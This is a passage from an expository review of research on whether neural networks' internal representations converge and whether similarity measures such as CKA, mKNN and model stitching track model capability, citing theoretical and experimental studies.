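Two networks can agree on some aspects of their geometry and not on others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders these kinds of agreement by strength. Exact agreement of a stronger kind guarantees every weaker kind, but not the reverse. The table lists four kinds.

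| What two networks agree on, strongest first | Where it comes in |
|---|---|
| All distances between inputs | The derivation of the PRH |
| All distances, up to a common scale | A linear CKA of 1 |
| The order of all distances, from the closest pair to the farthest | Two contrastive objectives in a simplified model |
| The *k* nearest neighbours of each input | An mKNN score of 1 |

Some of these kinds of agreement cannot be ranked against each other. For instance, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs follows from the order of all distances, but it neither determines each input's nearest neighbours nor follows from them. The PRH is a claim about the strongest kind of agreement. Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from mKNN, which is near the weak end, so it could be entirely sound without establishing the claim.

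The result in the third row of the table also casts doubt on part of the PRH. Shi and colleagues studied two learners with different contrastive objectives in a simplified world much like the one in the derivation. They prove that as the data grows, both learners come to agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. If one learner puts two inputs at squared distance *D*, the other puts them at 2(1 − e^(−*D*/2*t*)), where *t* is a constant of the simplified world. With *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73, so the second is still larger but no longer twice the first. The derivation of the PRH gives identical distances because both of its learners have the same kind of objective, but the hypothesis is meant to hold across objectives.

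Learners needed a great deal of data to agree even on order. In simulations with eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the exact order after about 270 million examples, and 94 did after about 17 billion. The prediction failed for ordinary image networks, which don't meet the theorem's assumptions. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs with different objectives disagreed even on nearest neighbours.

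### Contravariance: hard tasks and networks with nothing to spare

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins informally proposed the contravariance principle in 2024. According to this principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve the same task are more likely to resemble each other the harder the task is. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle in *Contravariance Theory*.

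The theorems concern two kinds of alignment. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual neurons match one to one, apart from their order and a rescaling of each neuron. The theorems show that under certain conditions weak alignment implies strong alignment, even though weak alignment sounds much easier to achieve.

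The reason is the nonlinear step between layers. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0, so its graph bends at 0. Suppose network A applies it to two quantities, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and network B applies it to *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂. A linear map turns A's numbers into B's before this step. Afterward, A's outputs bend where *z*₁ or *z*₂ is 0, while B's bend where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are equal or opposite. A linear map can't change where the outputs bend, so if the next layer uses them, the networks can't be weakly aligned after the step. Two networks that are weakly aligned both before and after it must therefore have bends in the same places, which means their neurons match.

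This applies only to neurons whose bends the task uses. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of such neurons, *m*, that a layer needs to solve it to a given accuracy. If the layer has *d* neurons, at least a share *m*/*d* of them must have a match in the other network. For example, if a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task needs 600, at least 60 percent of the layer's neurons must have a match.

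A second set of theorems assumes weak alignment only at the last layer. Under further conditions, strong alignment then spreads backwards through the earlier layers, which Yamins and Nayebi compare to a zip closing. Each layer must be minimal, meaning roughly that it has no redundant neurons, and the weights must avoid an exceptional set, which has probability zero if weights are spread evenly over all possible values. Trained weights are not spread evenly. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should tend to produce weights in the exceptional set, but they leave the question open. A version for approximate alignment adds a condition that keeps errors from growing without limit on the way back.

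Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks, and between networks and brains, is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. This doesn't establish that equally capable models must be alike inside, for two reasons. First, no one has measured how close real networks are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that *m*/*d* is often moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra neurons. Second, the theorems assume final layers that match on every input. Equal benchmark scores don't guarantee this, because two models that each solve 75 percent of the problems may fail on different ones.

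Similarity scores can be low even when all the conditions hold. In the earlier example, model C had one of A's features at ten times the size. Smaller outgoing weights can undo this difference, but the CKA between A and C is still only 0.71. A hundred copies of that feature's neuron, each with a hundredth of the outgoing weight, would lower CKA by the same amount. In a network with 100 equally strong, uncorrelated features, enough copies of a single one would bring the CKA with the original down towards 0.1. Yamins and Nayebi show that representational similarity analysis (RSA) has the same weakness, and that both measures fit the theory once the researcher removes such irrelevant differences. A nearly perfect linear CKA does, however, guarantee good weak alignment.

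They therefore predict that among highly capable networks, linear regression should track behaviour better than raw CKA or RSA, though this is still untested. An earlier study by Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but it included many poorly performing networks with random filters, to which the theory doesn't apply.

The theorems hold only in part for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Weak alignment spreads backwards through this stream, but the stream's individual coordinates need not match between networks. Matching parts should instead appear in the attention heads and in the small feed-forward network inside each layer. A researcher who compared the residual streams of two language models coordinate by coordinate could therefore find no match even if the theory were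 right.

Contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task, whereas the PRH concerns solutions to different tasks in a common world. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less guaranteed alignment in the second case, and they say the PRH still rests mostly on empirical evidence.

### The same function with different representations

The strongest theoretical evidence against inferring a network's structure from its ability comes from networks simple enough to analyse completely. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step. The input weights *W*₁ turn an input *x* into hidden activations *W*₁*x*, and the output weights *W*₂ turn these into the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output, because *Q*⁻¹ and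 *Q* cancel.

The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights ignore it or cancel it out, so optimal networks can have almost any hidden representation. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a task that places items in a hierarchy. They found an optimal network whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The similarities between items in this network are unrelated to the hierarchy.

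The reverse also happens. Changing only the output weights alters what the network does and leaves its hidden representation as it was.

Braun and colleagues then asked what could force a representation to reflect the task. They found that robustness to noise in the weights does, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't. Noise in the weights does the least damage when the hidden activations and output weights are small. The optimal networks that keep these smallest all have the same table of similarities between inputs, which is completely determined by the training data.

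These results concern what is possible, whatever the training method. They carry over at least partly to nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. They also added redundant neurons to trained networks in ways that exactly preserved the output. This left test error unchanged, but when the weights were disturbed, error rose faster than in the original networks.

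A similarity score could distinguish these networks from the originals even though an ordinary benchmark couldn't. The score would reflect a difference in how economical the networks are, not in what they can do. The same holds for linear regression between networks. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on whether each carried irrelevant information, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function.

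Contravariance is compatible with all this, because its theorems exclude redundant neurons and rely on bends that linear networks don't have. Both lines of work suggest that a shared task makes networks alike inside only when something also keeps them economical. Huh and colleagues give that role to the preference for simplicity. So the disagreement is largely about how economical ordinary training makes a network.

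Shi and colleagues tested this in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Under plain gradient descent, part of the representation's geometry depended on the random starting weights, and more data didn't remove this dependence. None of 48 pairs of training runs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA at any sample size. With weight decay or small starting weights, agreement was reliable from about 4,000 examples. Image networks followed the theory less closely. At 250,000 images, the representations they compared had matching neighbours in all 96 pairs even without weight decay, contrary to their prediction.

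### Similarity is sufficient for shared function but not necessary

A different approach asks what information a representation contains, regardless of its shape. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds any information about the answer once the other is known. In symbols, with representations *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ and answer *Y*,

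*I*(*Y*; *Z*₂ | *Z*₁) = *I*(*Y*; *Z*₁ | *Z*₂) = 0,

where *I* is the information that one quantity gives about another, given a third. Representational similarity has the same definition with the whole input *X* in place of *Y*.

If a task's answer is a function of the input, two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about the answer. Representational similarity therefore guarantees functional similarity on every such task. The converse is false because a task rarely requires all the information in the input. For example, two digit recognisers can be equally accurate even if one discards the thickness of the pen stroke and the other discards the slant.

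Between these extremes, tasks form a hierarchy in which similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser task derived from it. For example, if two networks' representations are equally informative about dog breeds, they are also equally informative about whether something is a dog.

The definitions assume an ideal reader that can extract any information. To make them practical, Almudévar and Ortega limit the reader, for example to a linear layer, and prove corresponding results for the information it can extract. They then made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that one layer could replace the other and keep at least 95 percent of the accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also met this threshold. All the comparisons were between networks of the same broad type, and none involved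 transformers or language.

Suppose tests have shown that model A can identify birds from photographs, and a layer of model B turns out to be equivalent to a layer of A. Then B's layer contains the information needed to identify birds, but B may still fail because its later layers may not use that information. The result doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues, who changed a network's outputs without changing its hidden layer, because Almudévar and Ortega's definition concerns what a suitable reader could extract from the layer.

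The guarantee is also exact only when the two representations are fully equivalent. Model D lost the small feature, so it has no information about the size of the animal or vehicle. Yet a linear map from D explains 99 percent of the variance in model C, a linear map from C explains all of the variance in D, and the two are 99 percent similar by Almudévar and Ortega's measure. A rare ability could depend on a feature as small as this one.

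Suppose network A can identify birds and network B's internal representations have little similarity to A's. We can't conclude anything about B's ability from this, because B may identify birds by other means. A benchmark is more useful here, because repeated failure under suitable conditions is evidence against an ability. Internal comparison can at best suggest that a model has the means to do something another model is known to do.

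### One ability, many mechanisms

Philosophers debated the same question about minds long before it arose for neural networks. In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that a mental state such as pain or hunger is a particular physical state of the brain. If that were so, an octopus could be hungry only if its nervous system were in the same physical state as a hungry mammal's. Putnam thought it very unlikely that the two animals shared such a state, and proposed that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning its causes and effects. Different physical mechanisms can fill the same role, a possibility philosophers call multiple realisation. Braun and colleagues cite similar cases in biology, where models of single neurons and of small circuits behave almost identically despite considerable differences in their makeup.

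On Putnam's view, the ability to add is whatever produces correct sums, and two networks can both have it with nothing else in common. Some networks do seem to solve the same task with different circuits. Critics of Putnam have made three replies that also apply to networks.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that the argument groups mental states into broad categories but compares brains in fine detail. "Hunger" covers states that vary a good deal between species, so a fair comparison would allow as much variation between brains. The same problem arises when choosing a similarity measure for networks. If two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, they don't match when compared position by position, but the distances between their representations of different inputs are identical.

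Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that two things realise a function differently only if they differ in ways that affect how they perform it. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design work in the same way, but a lever corkscrew works differently from a rack-and-pinion one. Rotating a representation resembles changing the metal. Kornblith and colleagues and their critics disagree about whether stretching it does too.

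Jaegwon Kim's 1992 reply is the most relevant to capability. "Jade" is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so testing jadeite gives no evidence about nephrite. Kim argued that, likewise, if a mental state has many different mechanisms, findings about one case don't extend to the others. This supports a realist view of capabilities, on which a capability is a single thing only if the same mechanism produces it in each case. Suppose two models both add three-digit numbers correctly, one by carrying digits and the other by combining memorised patterns. Only the first gives much reason to expect success with thirty-digit numbers. Comparing models internally would then help to show how far a test result for one applies to another, even if it couldn't replace the test.

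Current accounts of model capability are closer to Putnam's view. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and they spend much of the paper making that word precise for machine learning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, so a single failure does not establish that a model lacks a capability. Neither definition mentions a mechanism. On Harding and Sharadin's account, internal measurements could still be indirect evidence of capability. For instance, they could indicate that a model that fails a test contains the information it needs and might succeed with a better prompt.

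The word "Platonic" also raises a dispute about what converging networks would be converging on. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper, accepts the evidence for convergence and the mathematics but denies that they support talk of an ideal reality. The formalism compares networks only through relations between inputs, and the derivation ends in a co-occurrence statistic of the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper suggests that images and words line up because people use them together, under physical constraints, and that the shared geometry is a snapshot of practices that keep changing. Huh and colleagues leave room for this reading when they write that an "event" may be only an index that links observations, with no physical meaning.

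*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about. The neuron that Olah and colleagues found, which responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, might represent cats and sometimes respond to cars by mistake, or it might represent "cat or car". Similar activations in a second network wouldn't settle which interpretation is right. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the PRH may need to take into account how a system uses its representations in tasks.

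The choice of interpretation matters when ranking models by their closeness to a shared representation. If that representation reflects changing human practice, a reference model would need regular replacement, and closeness to it would measure agreement with current usage more than accuracy about the world.

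## Experiments that alter or swap layers: whether similarity tracks function

Theory does not settle how closely an ordinary trained network's internal representations reflect its abilities. To test this, researchers train networks that differ in one known respect, damage a layer by a known amount, or join the front of one network to the back of another. They then check whether similarity scores agree with the known differences or with direct measurements of function.

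### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues introduced a simple test of this kind together with CKA. They trained ten copies of a small ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they picked the most similar layer of another copy and counted how often the two were at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would succeed about 11 percent of the time.

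| Measure | Correct matches (percent) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| SVCCA, averaging squared correlations | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| CCA, averaging squared correlations | 10.6 |
| CCA, averaging correlations | 1.4 |

The table suggested that separately trained networks are alike even in their middle layers, and that earlier studies had found little in common there because their measures missed the similarity. Murphy and colleagues say CKA's greater sensitivity is why researchers came to see it as a promising way to compare networks with brains. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared five image classifiers with a larger architecture, ResNet-18, and again found that CKA was highest between corresponding layers.

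But CKA's advantage depends on the architecture. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers that translated English into German. Every measure now did far better than guessing, and linear CKA was not the best at any of the four points in a layer where they recorded activations. Across those points, its accuracy ranged from 74 to 96 percent, while PWCCA's ranged from 87 to 96 percent. All the layers of these transformers have the same width, and the test used 75,804 tokens, so it avoided the shortage of data that can make CCA useless for very wide layers.

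In the same paper, CKA helped explain why adding layers eventually reduced accuracy. Image classifiers with 10, 18, 34 and 66 layers reached 93.9, 94.8, 93.7 and 91.3 percent accuracy. CKA showed that more than half of the 66-layer network's layers were very similar to its last layer. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and its accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network. CKA had located layers that did not improve accuracy, but only the ordinary accuracy test showed that the deepest network was the worst.

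To pass the matching test, a measure only has to score the right layer higher than the wrong ones, which it can do while ignoring most of what a layer contains. Kornblith and colleagues found that the 64-neuron second-to-last layers of two copies of a small classifier shared only about ten dimensions, one for each class of photograph.

### Deleting parts of a layer

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a similarity measure should have two properties, named by analogy with medical and statistical tests. A measure has *sensitivity* if its score changes when function changes, and *specificity* if its score stays the same when function doesn't change.

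To test specificity, they compared pairs of BERT models, small language models from 2018, that differed only in their random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network, even the first or last. CKA did better. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model.

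To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. Principal components are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. After each deletion, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads only the layer's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change in score as detectable once it was bigger than the difference between two models with different seeds.

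| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80 percent at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55 percent | 75 percent |
| Procrustes distance | about 85 percent | 70 percent |
| CKA | 97 percent | 63 percent |

Guessing gives 50 percent on this task, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA detected a change. By then only about 23 of the layer's 768 components were left. Models C and D illustrated the same weakness earlier, that the largest few components determine almost the whole score.

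Deleting the largest components shows how strongly they affect CKA. *Geometric Stability* (2026) describes constructed data whose components shrink in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Removing only the largest lowered CKA with the original from 1 to 0.273, and removing the five largest lowered it to 0.043. The drop follows from the formula for CKA. For this data, the score is the square root of the remaining components' share of the sum of fourth powers, 1 + 1/16 + 1/81 + …, which is about 1.082. Removing the first term leaves 0.082, and √(0.082/1.082) is about 0.28. By the same arithmetic, keeping only the largest component would still give a CKA of 0.96.

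Neither number measures how much ability the network has lost, because that depends on which components a task uses. If the largest component encodes sentence length, deleting it may not affect how well the network recognizes film reviews.

### From damaged layers to models that differ in skill

Ding and colleagues then turned their two tests into a general procedure. They collected a set of representations, measured each one's accuracy on a task, and took the most accurate as the reference. For every other representation, they recorded the gap in accuracy from the reference and the distance from it according to the similarity measure. They then calculated the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances, which is 1 if greater distance always goes with a larger gap and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table gives some of the results.

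| What varied | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Probe on film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and components deleted | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed of the final training stage | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Reasoning with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
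| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

The correlations are high in the rows where the differences are large. An early layer of BERT carries much less usable information about a review than a late one, and a layer with most of its components missing carries much less than the intact layer. The correlations are at best moderate in the rows that compare whole models with similar training, which are the models a benchmark has to tell apart.

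The row on word overlap is the most encouraging for internal comparison. It covers 100 models trained from the same pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on pairs such as "The gardener thanked the baker" and "The baker thanked the gardener", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow. Ding and colleagues calculated the similarity scores from ordinary sentences only, so the activations on those sentences contained some sign of a weakness that accuracy on them did not reveal.

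However, they had to run the difficult test first to find the best model to use as the reference. They point out that a weak model may differ more from other weak models, which make different mistakes, than from strong ones. Distance from a weak reference would therefore not indicate how good a model is.

The encouraging result also did not hold for the last three rows, which Ding and colleagues present as a challenge for future measures. They suggest that accuracy varied less among those models, which would make any relationship harder to detect, and that the effects of two training stages may be harder to separate.

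### Changing the score without changing the function

If a measure tracks function, its score should not change much when function stays the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that it is often easy to change CKA substantially without changing function. In one demonstration, which Klabunde and colleagues describe in their survey, moving the activation of a single input in one of two identical representations lowered CKA from 1 to almost 0, yet the classes remained as easy to separate as before.

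A short calculation shows why. Suppose there are *n* inputs, and *x* is the centred activation of the input that the researcher moves. As it gets farther away, its dot product with itself swamps the rest of the similarity table, and CKA with the original approaches

‖*x*‖² / [(1 − 1/*n*) · ‖*K*‖],

where *K* is the original similarity table. If the activations vary equally in *d* directions, this is about √*d*/*n* for a typical input. With 10,000 inputs and 100 directions, one displaced input brings CKA down to about 0.001. The function can survive because a classifier cares mainly about which side of a boundary a point is on. If the researcher moves one picture of an elephant farther from the vehicles, a boundary between animals and vehicles still puts it on the right side. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, mKNN, would typically fall by no more than about 0.0002 in this example, because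 only the displaced input and the few that had it as a neighbour are affected.

In another experiment, Davari and colleagues altered several layers of a network so that the CKA scores between them matched values chosen in advance, while the network's behaviour hardly changed. If models were ranked by their CKA with a strong reference model, a developer could therefore train a model to score higher without making it better at anything, much as training on leaked questions can raise a benchmark score.

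These manipulations are deliberate, so they don't show that CKA scores of ordinary networks are usually misleading. Testing that requires comparing similarity with function across unaltered networks.

### ReSi: testing the measures on ordinary networks

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 24 similarity measures with six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of the tests measure whether similarity tracks function. For each, the researchers trained ten classifiers that differed only in their seed and compared the last hidden layers of all 45 pairs. One test calculates the rank correlation between the dissimilarity of a pair's layers and the difference in the two models' accuracy. The other does the same with the difference in their individual predictions. The measures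 of that difference include the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two models' probabilities for the possible answers are.

The table shows selected results for one architecture in each domain: GraphSAGE for graphs, BERT for text and ResNet-18 for images. Jaccard similarity resembles mKNN but divides the number of neighbours two lists share by the number that appear in either list.

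| Measure | Accuracy: graphs | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: images | Predictions: graphs | Predictions: text | Predictions: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Linear regression | 0.17 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
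| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

Similarity follows predictions better than it follows accuracy. This is plausible because equally accurate models can fail on different questions, and their representations may well reflect the difference. But the relationship with predictions is less useful to anyone who wants to replace a benchmark. None of the 24 measures had a correlation with accuracy above 0.42 in these three cases. For BERT, several correlations were clearly negative, so pairs scored as more alike tended to differ more in accuracy.

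The test is hard because models that differ only in seed usually have similar accuracies, and much of the difference may be luck. Low correlations here therefore don't rule out a stronger relationship among models of very different ability. But even a perfect correlation wouldn't show which of two models is better, because the researchers used the absolute difference in accuracy.

The remaining tests check whether a measure can recognise groups of networks with known differences, such as different amounts of data augmentation, or put the layers of one network in order. For one test, the researchers added a shortcut to the training data, an artificial clue that gave away the correct label for some groups of models and was useless for others. A measure scores 1 if every pair of models from the same group comes out more similar than any pair from different groups. CKA scored 1.00 for images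 and graphs but only 0.38 for text. Similarity scores can thus sometimes show that two models rely on different cues, which accuracy alone might not reveal, but they don't show which model relies on the shortcut.

No measure did well consistently. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure to suit their purpose, and that current studies often choose one without much justification.

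### Comparing several layers at once

Most of these measures compare one layer at a time, while accuracy depends on the whole network. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) combine several layers before comparing networks. They convert each layer's similarity table into a table of probabilities for a random walk, in which a walker at one input is more likely to step to similar inputs. They then multiply the tables of several layers. In the product, a step from input *i* to input *j* is likely if some third input is close to *i* in one layer and close to *j* in the next. This reinforces similarities that persist through the network and weakens those found in only one layer. Comparing the products of two networks with CKA gives a score they call AD-CKA, and comparing them with distance correlation, a related measure, gives AD-DistCorr.

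On the ReSi test of accuracy, AD-CKA raised the correlation for BERT from −0.06 with ordinary CKA to 0.43. For SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, it rose from 0.48 to 0.58, though an existing variant of Procrustes distance reached 0.57. AD-DistCorr reached 0.74 for differences in SmolLM2's predictions, the highest of all the measures. On the antonym and number tests that Ding and colleagues set as a challenge, AD-CKA had correlations of 0.41 and 0.20, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for CKA.

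So part of the earlier weakness came from looking at a single layer. But the gains were uneven. For images, the best correlation with accuracy was 0.38 on ResNet-18 but only 0.18 on the deeper ResNet-101, and both came from a variant that uses one layer. In the language model, layers spread throughout the model worked best for accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for predictions. Someone with a new model and no test results would therefore have to decide in advance which layers to combine. The method can't include them all, because multiplying many tables together loses the differences between inputs.

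### Stitching two networks together

Stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's activations, instead of relying on the formula. To stitch network A to network B, a researcher follows these steps.

1. Freeze the weights of both trained networks, so that they can't change.
2. Keep the layers of A up to some point and the layers of B after some point.
3. Put a small connecting layer between them. If A's last remaining layer has 1,000 neurons and B's next layer expects 3,000 numbers, a linear map can convert one into the other.
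4. Train only the connecting layer.
5. Measure the accuracy of the combined network and compare it with B's own.

In step 4, the researcher can fit the connecting layer so that its outputs resemble the activations B would have had at that point, or train it so that the combined network gives the right final answers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes a least-squares version of the first approach, which leads to the same score as linear regression. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) uses a method between the two when it compares stitching with CKA on two sets of images. The paper notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, whereas a stitched network's accuracy can be read like any other accuracy. It also repeats the comparison on altered images that A represents in the same way as the originals, and finds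 that stitching and CKA can disagree considerably on them.

Stitching can distinguish cases that CKA barely separates, such as the small models C and D from the earlier example. C had one of A's two features enlarged tenfold, and D had lost the other, which encoded size. A connecting layer can shrink the enlarged feature, so the front of C works with the back of A. The front of D does not work with the back of A if the task involves size, because no connecting layer can restore the missing information. The result also depends on which model supplies the front, since the front of A could supply everything the back of D needs.

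Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak argued for the method in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). They found that good networks of the same architecture could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy, even when one had learned from labelled images and the other without labels. The early layers of a network that was wider, or had trained on more data or for longer, could also improve a weaker network. This comes closer to ranking models than any symmetric score does, but the ranking is based on the combined network's accuracy on labelled examples, so researchers still need a labelled test set.

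In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Damian Smith, Harvey Mannering and Antonia Marcu argue that successful stitching does not show that two networks have similar representations. They successfully stitched together classifiers that relied on very different cues. They also stitched networks trained on unrelated tasks and other kinds of data, and even clusters of random noise, into image classifiers.

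The noise result is possible because random clusters can still identify the class. For example, a front end could turn every picture of a handwritten 3 into a point in one random cluster and every 7 into a point in another. The connecting layer would only have to move each cluster to a place that the back end classifies as the right digit. The stitched network would then be accurate, though the front end passes on nothing about the shape of the strokes. Success shows that the front end's activations separate the classes in a form the connecting layer can use. It doesn't show that both networks arrived at the classes in the same way or would give the same answers on a new task, such as judging whether two digits are in the same handwriting.

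Failure is also ambiguous, because the front end may lack the necessary information or may hold it in a form that a simple connecting layer can't convert. A more powerful connecting layer would reduce this problem, but it might solve part of the task itself.

### The same picture from different networks

Networks that perform equally well can also differ in how they organise what they compute, which stitching and similarity scores do not capture. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley examined this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so researchers can check its entire output and display each hidden neuron as a picture.

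Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the hidden neurons looked very different. In the evolved networks, neurons tended to correspond to meaningful parts and regularities of the picture, such as its symmetry. Changing a single weight in the network that draws a skull could open or close the skull's mouth. In the networks trained by gradient descent, similar changes tended to distort the picture in ways that made no visual sense.

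Kumar and colleagues call this disorder a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity separately in several places, and entangled because changing one aspect of the picture disturbs others that should be independent. Braun and colleagues deliberately built networks with the same function and odd representations, whereas this disorder came from standard training.

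A benchmark that compared the pictures would give both kinds of network a perfect score. The difference might appear only when someone tried to build on the networks, for instance by training a skull network to draw the skull with its mouth open. Kumar and colleagues suspect that similar disorder in large models harms generalisation, creativity and the ability to keep learning. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it used tiny networks that each draw one picture, which are very different from language models. A low similarity score between the two skull networks also wouldn't show which was better organised. The researchers found that out by looking at the neurons and changing the weights.

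Experiments like these therefore let a researcher claim only that two layers preserve similar distances between the inputs tested, or that one layer can replace another on the task tested. Such findings can show that a layer is redundant or suggest that two models rely on different cues. Ranking the networks requires knowing which performs better, and every experiment here determined that by running the networks on a task and scoring the results.

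## Surveys of models with the same kind of input: whether better models are more alike

The experiments so far used networks that researchers had trained or altered for the purpose. In a survey, researchers instead give existing models the same inputs and check whether the more capable ones have more similar representations. This is closer to what a benchmark does, but existing models differ in many ways, so a resemblance among the best ones can have several causes.

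### Strong vision models resemble one another on average

Huh and colleagues tested their 78 vision models on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 image classification tasks. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on each model's representation and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80 percent of the best model's performance. They grouped the models by performance and calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score, mKNN, within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a separate collection of scenes. The groups that solved more tasks had higher average similarity, while the weak models varied more.

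A group's average similarity can hide exceptions. Suppose a group has 15 strong models, 14 of which score 0.4 with one another, while the last works differently and scores 0.1 with each of them. The odd model is in only 14 of the 105 pairs, so the average is still 0.36.

The mix of models could also explain the trend. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets, an older type of image network, trained by contrastive learning on many different image collections, some of them artificial. Another 17 were vision transformers, some of them very large, and the last was an untrained ResNet. If the weak groups consisted mostly of networks that had each learned from a different kind of artificial image, those networks would differ for that reason alone. The trend also depended on the choice of measure. When Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend.

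Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, varied the architecture less, mainly studying ConvNeXt, a family of image networks that comes in many sizes. To compare two models, they reduced each one's activations to 300 principal components, used linear regression to predict each model's components from the other's, and averaged the variance explained in the two directions. Groups of models with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, again had higher average similarity, so differences in architecture can't fully explain the pattern.

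Size and training data could still explain the result. In the same study, the logarithm of a model's parameter count correlated at about 0.95 with its ImageNet accuracy. Counting parameters requires no activations, so an internal measure is useful only if it predicts accuracy better than size does, or distinguishes better from worse models of the same size.

### Similarity to the best model as a score

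Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, measured how similar individual models of molecules and materials are to a strong reference model. The 59 models in their survey take inputs such as text codes for molecules, the positions of atoms in space, or protein sequences. Many are interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. The survey uses four measures to compare the models' last hidden layers.

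| Measure | What it captures |
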